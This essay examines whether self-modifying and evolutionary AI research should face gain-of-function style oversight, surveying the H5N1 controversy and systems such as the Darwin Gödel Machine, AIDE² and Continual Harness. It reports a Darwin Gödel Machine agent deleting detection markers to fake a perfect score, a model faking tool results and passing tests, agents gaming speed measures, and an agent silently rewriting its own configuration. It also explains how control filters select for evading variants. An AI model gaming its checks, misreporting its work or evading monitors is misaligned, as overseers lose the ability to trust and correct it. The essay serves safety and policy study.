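# Should self-modifying and evolutionary AI research face gain-of-function style oversight?

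## What gain-of-function oversight is and why it is proposed for AI

Gain-of-function research is experimental work that gives an organism new or stronger properties. People argue about a small part of it, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat in order to study it. Governments and research institutions oversee that part with review committees, laboratory rules and sometimes funding bans. Some scientists now want similar oversight for AI experiments in which a system rewrites its own code or many variants evolve through repeated copying, variation and selection. Whether that would be wise depends on how similar the two kinds of research are and how well oversight has worked in biology, neither of which is obvious.

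People have speculated about machines that improve themselves for decades, but by January 2026 *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into its systems, as Scientific American reported. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision (Fortune, 2026).

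The amount of code engineers ship is a crude measure of progress, because eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times the progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of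 the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026.

The comparison with living things became prominent in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned in *PNAS* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The American model that AI oversight could copy is only a few months old. In July 2026, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the country's earlier pathogen rules and barred federal funding for what it defines as dangerous gain-of-function research.

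### The ferret experiments

Gain-of-function research became a public controversy because of experiments on bird flu. In the early 2000s, the H5N1 strain occasionally infected people, with death rates above 60 percent, but it did not spread easily between them. Virologists worried that it might evolve to do so while staying as deadly. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* describes how two laboratories independently looked for genetic markers associated with spread between mammals. The laboratories were led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo.

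Fouchier and Kawaoka both worked with ferrets, a common stand-in for people in influenza research. Imperiale and Casadevall (2016), in *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, describe the two papers together, saying that the researchers passed H5N1 through ferrets and obtained viruses that could spread between the animals through the air. Kawaoka's experiment was of a different type from Fouchier's but led to the same general conclusion. Fouchier presented his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Every mutation in his modified virus already existed in some natural strain, though no single strain had them all. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* infers that the wild virus could already have been on its way to spreading between people.

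Knowing the mutations was supposed to help in two ways. Health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses and get an early warning, and vaccine makers could start work before a pandemic did. An ethical analysis titled *Gain-of-Function Research* collects the objections to both hopes:

- A natural pandemic strain might differ from the laboratory one, in which case neither the surveillance nor the vaccine would fit it.
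- International surveillance was probably too weak to catch the dangerous sequence in time.
- The 2009 swine flu pandemic suggested that early detection might not matter much, because so little can contain a pandemic influenza once it has emerged.
- Given how the vaccine industry works, companies were unlikely to develop and stockpile a vaccine in advance.

These objections are about whether anyone could act on the experiments' findings, so a person can think the work was good virology and still find the objections persuasive.

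According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier called the experiment "stupid" and its product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, feared that someone would use the published details to build a weapon, and recommended that the two papers appear without them. Other critics objected to the virus existing at all, since a laboratory accident might start the pandemic that the work was meant to help prevent. The two fears call for different remedies, since withholding details addresses only the first and better laboratory containment only the second.

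### Five tools under one name

"Gain-of-function style oversight" combines several tools that can be used separately: a definition of the research it covers, review before an experiment starts, containment, limits on publication, and funding bans or pauses.

Oversight depends on a definition of the research it covers. When Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleagues agreed to pause their work in January 2012, they defined the paused research by its outcome. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered any work with highly pathogenic H5N1 that leads to viruses more transmissible in mammals. A rule for AI would need a similar definition, and there is no agreed one. Rana and Singh (2026) criticize the April warning on this point in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They argue that regulators can't control the copying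 of AI systems until they have a reproducible way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need such control.

Advance review means that someone other than the researcher decides, before an experiment starts, whether and how it may proceed. In American biology, this is often done by an institutional biosafety committee, a research institution's local committee for reviewing work with recombinant DNA and hazardous biological agents. Funding agencies may add their own review. The H5N1 projects show why timing matters. They had passed their reviews, and according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, everyone who dealt with the approvals understood the projects to fit national and international plans for influenza research. The biosecurity board considered the work only after the papers had gone to journals, when the viruses already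 existed.

Containment is the set of barriers that keep an experiment from affecting the world outside it. Biologists grade their laboratories by biosafety level, from 1 to 4, with more dangerous organisms requiring higher levels. AI researchers have no generally accepted equivalent, but familiar measures could form the basis of one, such as keeping machines off the internet, limiting account permissions, capping computing power, and blocking the system from copying itself.

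In 2011, the biosecurity board asked for limits on publication. Applied to AI, such limits would mean withholding the code, the method, or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves).

The bluntest oversight tool is a moratorium, a temporary halt to a class of research. Scientists can agree to one themselves, or a government can impose one by withholding funds. Both happened after the H5N1 experiments. A government can stop most of a field's research this way if it funds most of the field, which is much closer to true of academic virology than of frontier AI.

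People do pick and choose among these. The influenza researchers of 2012 paused their experiments even though they defended them as safe and important. The biosecurity board wanted details cut from the papers but still available to people with a legitimate need to know. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) made an early proposal of this sort for AI in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They would extend the framework for "dual-use research of concern" to language models. The term refers to legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misapply to cause serious harm. They rewrote seven categories of worrying biology experiments for AI, so that a category about pathogens that evade detection became one about digital systems whose behaviour nobody can predict or detect. Yet they did not expect research to halt, and they thought much of the framework's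 value lay in making people politically aware of what AI could do. Their examples are also more about human misuse, such as disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, than about systems that change themselves.

The word "pacing", now common in arguments about slowing AI down, has the same problem. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* calls it vague and notes that it could cover many different policies. Someone who supports "pacing" or "gain-of-function rules for AI" has not said which measures they would accept.

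### Which AI research is at issue

Self-modifying AI changes its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights and keeps the changes. A mild case is a programming assistant that writes a tool one day and uses it the next, while a stronger case is a system that retrains its own weights.

In evolutionary AI, researchers produce many variants of a system, test them and build on those that score best. The variants don't have to modify themselves, because an outside program can do all the copying and altering. The ferret work was somewhat similar, in that the animals served to select for viruses that spread.

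Müller, Steels and Szathmáry focus more narrowly on what they call evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control the copying, as a farmer does with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls, and whatever copies itself best becomes common, whether or not anyone wanted it. The ferret experiments fit the breeder scenario, and the fear was that a leak would lead to the ecosystem scenario.

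AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The Anthropic figures on code refer to this kind of automation. A model can write most of a company's code without altering itself, because it can work on the company's tools or on the model that will replace it, while people decide what to build.

Recursive self-improvement is AI R&D automated to the point where each AI generation builds the next with little or no human involvement. AISI applies the term to full automation, with no human intervention needed, while Fortune applies it to models that build their successors with little human intervention. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could arrive before most institutions are ready.

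People easily confuse self-modifying AI with recursive self-improvement because they describe both as AI that "improves itself". According to Turing Post, today's self-improving agents mostly improve how they work (their prompts, tools, memory and code), while recursive self-improvement would change how models are created, including their data, architectures and training methods. An agent that rewrites its prompts, for example, still runs on the same model.

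These differences affect which activities a rule would cover. Read literally, a rule against self-modification would cover a programming assistant that saves a tool for later use, but not a company whose engineers use this year's model to build next year's, which is where most of the measured acceleration is. A rule about AI R&D automation would cover the company but might well miss a small group that lets programs copy and mutate on rented machines. Biology has less of this problem, or at least a different one, because what people fear there is always some property of an organism.

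### What "AI gain-of-function" can mean

The phrase also has an older and wider use. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* separated ordinary AI capabilities, which people want, from gain of function, meaning AI systems' ability to do things "that no sane person wants them to do". The post's example was a model's ability to detect whether it is deployed in the real world. A model with this ability could behave well during tests and differently once deployed. The author, who admitted to being fairly confused about the topic, treated the two classes as ends of a spectrum and thought that where recursive self-improvement falls on it depends on how seriously one already takes AI risk.

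This definition covers a good deal of safety research. For example, to test a detector for models that are acquiring the abilities to disempower humans, a researcher probably has to give a model some of those abilities, which is gain-of-function research under the post's definition. If such research were banned, nobody could test the detector before it was needed. The virologists made much the same argument for their ferret experiments. One reply in the thread proposed a narrower definition, on the grounds that the term in biology refers to specific functions such as transmissibility and host range, so it would be useful to name the specific functions that are dangerous to develop in AI. Another reply called all technological development gain-of-function research on matter, a definition that is hard to refute but too broad to help a regulator.

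A third use of the phrase concerns AI that helps people design pathogens. This is a biosecurity question about what a person might do with a model's help, and it arises even if the model never changes. The dispute over self-modifying and evolutionary AI is about whether the system itself can change in ways its makers did not choose, and whether it can spread.

There are four positions on what to do about that. The first, which builds on the warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, is that experiments that could make AI evolvable should pass an outside review before they start, and that humans should strictly control the copying of such systems. The second is that AI bred by its developers remains domesticated and needs no special oversight. The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes the evolutionary argument for this view in a reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper. The third is to oversee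 the companies that build the most capable models instead of single experiments. Its supporters argue that the risk comes from how a whole company automates its research. The fourth is that the most dangerous of this research should stop, at least until someone can show how to do it safely.

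## How self-modifying and evolutionary AI systems work

The four positions assume different things about how much of the process people still control. In the published systems people usually control a good deal of it, though not always the same parts. Most of these systems run some version of a five-step loop:

- Copy: a rule picks an existing version of the system to start from. Researchers nearly always write this rule in advance.
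- Vary: something alters the copy. In older evolutionary programs this was random mutation. In most current ones a language model proposes the change, so people decide less here than at any other step.
- Test: the new version attempts a set of tasks and gets a score. Researchers choose the tasks and write the scoring program.
- Select: another rule, again usually fixed, uses the scores to decide which versions may have descendants.
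- Store: the software saves the new version, either in a growing archive or in place of the old one.

Most current systems modify their harness, the ordinary code that gives a language model instructions, lets it use tools and keeps track of what it has done. Editing a harness is much cheaper than retraining the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests its rewrites on programming problems instead of proving that they help.

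A run starts with an archive that holds one simple coding agent, made of a language model and two tools. One tool runs shell commands and the other views and overwrites files. In each round, the software picks a parent from the archive. Every agent *i* has a score $\alpha_i$, the fraction of test problems it solved, and a number $n_i$ of children that can still edit code. Its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

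and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the problems and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After four working children its weight falls to 0.1, which is only about twice the weight of a childless agent that solves 20 percent. So good agents reproduce more, but the search drifts away from agents that have already had many chances, and even a poor agent can have descendants.

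Next, a language model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a problem the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a bug report. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then implements the proposal in its own code, which produces the child. In this self-modifying step, a parent that is better at coding should also be better at editing itself.

The software tests the child in stages. It first uses ten problems to check whether the child can still edit code, and discards it if it can't. Almost half the children in the main run failed this way. The software tests the others on 50 more problems, and the most promising on another 140. Every child that passes the first stage enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The model's weights, the test problems and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

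Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix real faults in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot sets smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
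| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from a sample of 50 problems. On the full benchmark the improvement was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The archive seems to have mattered more than the self-modification. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything that came after. With the archive but no self-modification, it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. A rule covering only systems that edit themselves would have missed that version.

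The changes were fairly ordinary engineering. For example, the agents gained the ability to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best. The model proposing improvements had access to SWE-bench's private tests, so answers could have leaked into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, which counts against a leak.

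It is less clear how well such gains carry over to a different language model. When the researchers gave the agent evolved on SWE-bench a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent, against 19 percent for the starting agent with the same model. But the agent evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point over the starting agent when they switched its model. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a loss in a different system, where a harness evolved with Anthropic's Opus scored 68.41 when first moved to Google's Gemini, below the unevolved harness's 73.89.

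A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly in model usage fees. The researchers ran every agent with time limits and restricted network access in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept it from altering the host computer. They monitored the agents' changes, kept a full record of each agent's ancestry, and did not use the evolved agents on real software. They published the code with a warning against running it outside a sandbox. They judged that their own work was never unsafe but that scaled-up versions could be.

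### The systems of 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine is still the clearest worked example, but its scores are out of date. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. One is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents partly by how well their descendants have performed. Another, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to improve, and the agents couldn't change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor by a team that included the original lead author, made that procedure part of the agent's own editable code. The new system gained about as much on Polyglot as the old one, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots. This matters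 because getting better at those tasks doesn't automatically make an agent better at editing code.

Some of the hyperagents added a persistent memory and a way of tracking their past performance. Agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots were then better at producing graders for mathematics solutions, a task they hadn't evolved on. Nearly all of the benefit came from their improved method for making further improvements, which is closer to what people usually mean by recursive self-improvement. But the weights and tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

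AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, probably has the best claim to be the strongest published self-improving system of 2026. AI companies also automate research internally, so unpublished systems may be stronger. *Hyperagents* tests its system on different tasks, so the scores can't settle which of the two is stronger. But AIDE² works on AI research itself, and it beat a serious human-made competitor.

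AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve code for AI research tasks, such as training a model to do well on some measure, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent examines the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. A rewrite survives only if it raises the inner agent's average score on data the inner agent can never access. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't score higher simply by spending more.

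In one eight-day run without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which seven were accepted. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Staff at Weco AI, the company behind the work, had developed their own research agent over two years, and it scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, and it matched or beat the company's agent on all of them. Two further runs also found improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites.

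The main run was recursive only in a limited sense, because the agent doing the rewriting was Weco's human-engineered one, which stayed the same throughout. Improvement would compound only if the evolved agents were also better at rewriting agents. To check this, the researchers ran what they call the ignition test, which put a partly evolved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered one. Over three runs each, the average final scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say a decisive test would be too expensive. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review that places AIDE² at the capability frontier, also leaves open whether such gains keep compounding.

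Advance review of an experiment like this would have to focus on the loop and its limits, because nobody knows the edits until the run produces them. Inspecting the result afterwards is not a full substitute for advance review. Srikanth and colleagues found their evolved agents complex and hard to interpret, and could not tell which parts improved performance and which were left over from earlier rounds.

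### When an agent games its test

In an additional experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote a fake tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call. Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 through legitimate changes, including better logging and the removal of fake results from the text. Another scored 2 after two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This left the fault in place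 but stopped the check from detecting it.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. But hiding the code was not enough, because the agents could still edit the logging that the check relied on.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) explain mathematically why more search doesn't fix a flawed measure. They model a population whose environment has just changed and compare three ways of adapting. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and the better-adapted ones gradually outnumber the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned. In agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates variants of itself and keeps the one that an evaluator rates best. In one simulated example, removing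 99 percent of the loss caused by the change took about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution, 22 under Lamarckian evolution and 6 under agent-directed evolution with a single variant per generation.

Behaviour in this model is a single number *f* between 0 and 1, and the environment has a best value *p*. The growth that a population loses by behaving differently is

$$R_p(f) = p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

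which is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Each variant moves a random part of the way towards the evaluator's target, and learning closes some of the remaining gap. Now suppose the evaluator's target is wrong. Measured against that target, the loss still shrinks towards zero, exactly as fast as it would with a correct one. The true loss settles at a level above zero, and generating more variants only gets the agent to the wrong place sooner.

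For instance, suppose behaviour starts at 0.40, the best value is 0.60, and the evaluator's target is 0.50. The formula gives an initial true loss of about 0.081. At first the true loss and the measured loss fall together, so nothing looks wrong. Then the true loss gets stuck at about 0.020 while the measured loss keeps falling.

Lo and Zhao's population eventually recovers, because natural selection acts on how many offspring survive, and a separate lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the misled one. A laboratory loop has no such correction unless researchers build one in. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reproduced according to its score, whether or not the score was valid.

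Lo and Zhao cite the deleted markers as an example of their concern, but the example matches it only loosely. Their evaluator has a fixed, mistaken target, whereas the agent interfered with the measurement itself. In both cases, though, the selection rule uses only the score. An edit that fakes success counts as much as one that achieves it, and a search that tries more edits has more chances to find one that fakes it.

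In AIDE², the agents cheated less as they improved. Srikanth and colleagues tested them on writing faster code for graphics chips, a task not used in selection, and checked whether the speed-ups held up in real use. The starting agent gamed the measure in 55 percent of cases and the final one in 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the human-engineered agent. The test had only 38 cases, so the drop was from about 21 to about 12, and the researchers don't know which rewrites caused it. Selecting on hidden data may have helped, since a trick that worked only on the visible score would not have survived.

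In AIDE², one of the scoring scripts crashed whenever a single test failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. The researchers note that the patch repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this agent but less so about the set-up, because an agent that can patch the program that scores it might later patch it in its own favour.

### Tierra, AlphaEvolve and Continual Harness

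In all the systems described so far, somebody decided what counts as better. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s, is the classic example of digital evolution with no set tasks or fitness score. Ray placed one self-copying program, 80 instructions long, in the memory of a simulated computer and let it reproduce with occasional random errors. The programs competed for memory and processor time. When memory filled up, the simulation deleted the oldest programs, but it removed those that made many errors sooner.

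Parasites soon evolved, which were programs of about 45 instructions that had lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. The simulation allowed this because a program could execute another's code, though not overwrite it. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves. Ray still set the mutation rate, the amount of memory and the rule for deletion, but he did not choose which programs survived.

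Of the systems discussed here, Ray's Tierra is the closest to the ecosystem scenario that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe, except that Ray confined the whole ecosystem to a simulated computer. He did this partly for safety, because Tierra's programs could not run directly on a real one. Tierra shows that selection for copying can produce exploitation that nobody intended. But its organisms were only a few dozen instructions long, so it provides little evidence about whether a modern AI agent could sustain itself in the same way.

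AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is evolutionary but not self-modifying under the definitions used here. A user supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it, Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps and builds on programs that score well. This process changes the user's program but not AlphaEvolve itself. Lo and Zhao group it with the Darwin Gödel Machine because both propose changes, evaluate them and build on the successes.

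AlphaEvolve can still contribute to better AI. One program it evolved for scheduling jobs recovered, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 percent. Since Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, this is a feedback loop, but it is weak and slow, and engineers decide which code to use and when to train the next model. AIDE² has since gone further by applying the same kind of search to the research agent itself.

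*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises one agent as it plays, without keeping a population. The agent played the video games Pokémon Red and Emerald using only the screen, a text map of the visible area and eight buttons. At regular intervals, the same language model acts as a "refiner" and checks the recent record of play for signs of failure, such as walking in circles. It then edits the agent's instructions, helper agents, reusable skills and memory. The game never restarts, and each edit takes effect at the next step without first having to beat a rival version.

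With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median run on Emerald reached every milestone for about $130, while a version without refinement reached 98 percent of them for $215. With Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, refinement made the results worse. The method therefore depends on a model that can diagnose its own failures. In another version of the experiment, the weights changed too. An open-weight model, Gemma 4, trained on its own play after a stronger model had corrected the weak stretches, and got further into the game as training went on.

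Since nothing screens an edit before it takes effect, mistakes can persist. In an earlier Pokémon project by some of the same researchers, an agent deleted a menu tool, wrote a new one and saved a note in its memory to trust the new tool's output. It then called the tool in the wrong format and spent 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, without making progress.

The method has worked outside Pokémon. In a follow-up post also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that it scored 20.54 percent on 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games come without stated rules, at a cost of $774. Another agent using the same model scored 8.25 percent for $5,674. Saved skills accounted for 62 percent of Continual Harness's actions, and their code ran in a sandbox. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a later agent that builds on Continual Harness and adds some protection against bad edits.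 The agent records the reason for each edit, can return to earlier versions, and has a basic set of instructions that no edit can change.

Some agents in everyday use have fewer limits. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own accounts and files. The agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Add-ons for OpenClaw now let it alter its configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user. The account of the incident is second-hand and doesn't show how common such changes are. But the incident meets the definition of self-modification as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and no researcher was keeping an archive when it happened.

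The experimental systems compare as follows:

| System | What can change | Who sets the goal | Who controls copying | What it can reach outside its test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra (early 1990s) | The programs' own instructions | Nobody; whatever copies itself best spreads | The programs copy themselves, within Ray's limits on memory and processor time | Nothing; the programs run only on a simulated computer |
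| AlphaEvolve (2025) | The program that a user submits | The user, through a scoring function | A fixed search procedure | Google's computing systems, through code that engineers choose to deploy |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's code, including its prompts and tools | Researchers, through coding benchmarks | A fixed rule that favours high scores and few children | Commercial language models and a copy of common software packages; restricted network access |
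| Hyperagents (2026) | The agent's code, including its procedure for improving itself | Researchers, through tasks in several fields | A fixed rule in the main experiments | Outside language models; otherwise a sandbox |
| AIDE² (2026) | The research agent's code | Researchers, through hidden scores on AI research tasks | A fixed rule that keeps the best-scoring agent | Language models from Anthropic and Google |
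| Continual Harness (2026) | Instructions, helper agents, skills and memory; in one version, weights | Researchers, through the choice of game | No copying during a run; researchers can load a saved harness into a new one | Google's language models |

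## The case for reviewing evolvable AI experiments in advance

Tierra was the only system in that comparison whose programs copied themselves, and Ray kept it inside a simulated computer. In *Evolvable AI* (*PNAS*, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people may lose this kind of control over copying. Most of the safeguards they propose apply to copying and release. Reviewing experiments in advance applies their reasoning earlier, because an experiment can give a system the ability to copy itself before anyone has considered whether it should have that ability.

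### From copying to selfish behaviour

The argument starts from the fact that anything can evolve, with or without DNA or cells, if it gets copied, the copies inherit small differences, and some of those differences lead to more copies. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that people might reuse, fine-tune or deploy one version of an AI more than another because it performs better. Cattle on a farm meet these conditions, and so did the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so meeting them doesn't by itself make a system dangerous.

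Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same conditions. He argued that under them natural selection would distort the AI population against human interests, and that the only open question is how much. Müller and colleagues are more careful. On Boudry's reading in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they think AI is getting close to Darwinian evolution but don't claim that it has reached it.

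Self-copying programs can emerge without a designer, at least in very simple settings. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Richards (2026) started with random 32-byte programs that mutated and interacted in pairs. Programs that copied themselves emerged, although nobody had written any copying code. Richards also let programs interact more often if they evaluated a polynomial correctly, and copying and problem-solving then evolved together. This supports the first step of the argument, but a 32-byte program needs very few instructions to copy itself. A large language model has to move a huge file to another machine and get it running there, so we can learn little from the experiment about how easily one could start copying itself.

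The second step concerns the ecosystem scenario, where Müller and colleagues expect selfish behaviour by default. "Selfish" here means only that a trait helps its carrier get copied. Their examples include Tierra's parasites and Avida, a digital evolution platform in which programs had their own protected memory and earned rewards for logic tasks. In Avida, conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex functions.

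This evidence supports the general tendency fairly well, since similar behaviour appeared in digital worlds that were built differently. It is weaker as a forecast about AI agents, because copying was easy in those worlds and the experimenters had decided not to interfere. The April paper concedes that self-improving systems remain in sandboxes and that known agents can't yet fully replicate themselves. By July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, were citing experiments in which models had done so. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, reports that Anthropic warned in October that self-replicating AI was coming soon, but considers the threat less novel than it seems.

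### Why partial control can backfire

Widespread use of an antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones with less competition. Pesticides do the same with pests. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control evolving AI to select for resistance in the same way "unless 100% efficient", because the variants that evade a control are the ones that reproduce.

A stricter filter removes more self-copying programs, but it can also make the ones that evade it dominant sooner. Suppose a million programs each leave two copies per generation and then shut down. A filter deletes 99 percent of the copies, but one program has a change that hides its copies from the filter. After three generations, eight ordinary programs and eight hidden ones are left, and the hidden ones keep doubling while the ordinary ones die out. If the filter deletes only 90 percent, the hidden programs need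 six generations to catch up. To prevent this entirely, a filter would have to catch every variant, including ones that don't exist yet.

In a small AI example of this, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect fakes. This was only one lineage in one experiment, but it shows that a check can select for ways around itself even in the breeder scenario.

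### Breeding for intelligence

People have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, but Müller and colleagues argue that selection in AI is more likely to weaken human control. Breeders selected for traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". For example, an agent that gets better at editing code also gets better at editing the code that monitors it.

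The published evidence on this step is mixed. The deleted markers fit it, but in AIDE² the agents gamed their test less often as they became more capable. Boudry objects that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a motive to escape. But the step requires only that ability and controllability be linked, so that selecting for one can change the other, and in coding agents they clearly are linked. How often the change weakens control is an empirical question that AIDE²'s small test can't settle. The reply to Boudry adds that people can judge complex systems only by their behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

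A system doesn't need to outsmart people in general to harm them. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Humans have weak points too, and Müller and colleagues mention the appetite for sugar and the desire for affection, which current language models can already exploit. Harm can also be indirect and happen without manipulation. When cyanobacteria began producing oxygen through photosynthesis, they made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms. Evolving AI could do indirect damage too, because it uses resources that people need. An efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert some that are vital to human survival, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

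These examples show that simple things can do great harm. They are less useful for estimating how likely a new kind of replicator is to do so, since rabies evolved in mammals over a long time and most microbes never become anything like it. But they do affect where a rule should start. If Müller and colleagues are right, a law that applies only to AI with human-level intelligence would come too late. The milestone they care about is when AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity.

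They cautiously suggest that passing this point could amount to a major evolutionary transition, a reorganisation of life on the scale of those Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described in a 1995 book. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts seven or eight of these in nearly four billion years. But AI still depends on people for its maintenance, and the policies of those who deploy it still limit open-ended evolution. The case for oversight doesn't depend on the claim, because a replicator could do serious damage without bringing about such a transition.

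### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

AI systems can pass on traits they acquire, while animals mostly pass on only the genes they were born with. For example, an agent can write a lesson into its instructions, and every later copy will start with it.

AI systems can also combine parts from different lineages. Developers often change a model's behaviour by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and they can merge the weights of several models into one. Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria passing resistance genes to each other. A useful adapter made for one model could spread to many others built on the same base.

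The third advantage is that variation no longer has to be random. A language model can read public code, identify what a system lacks and write the missing code. The Darwin Gödel Machine already works much like this.

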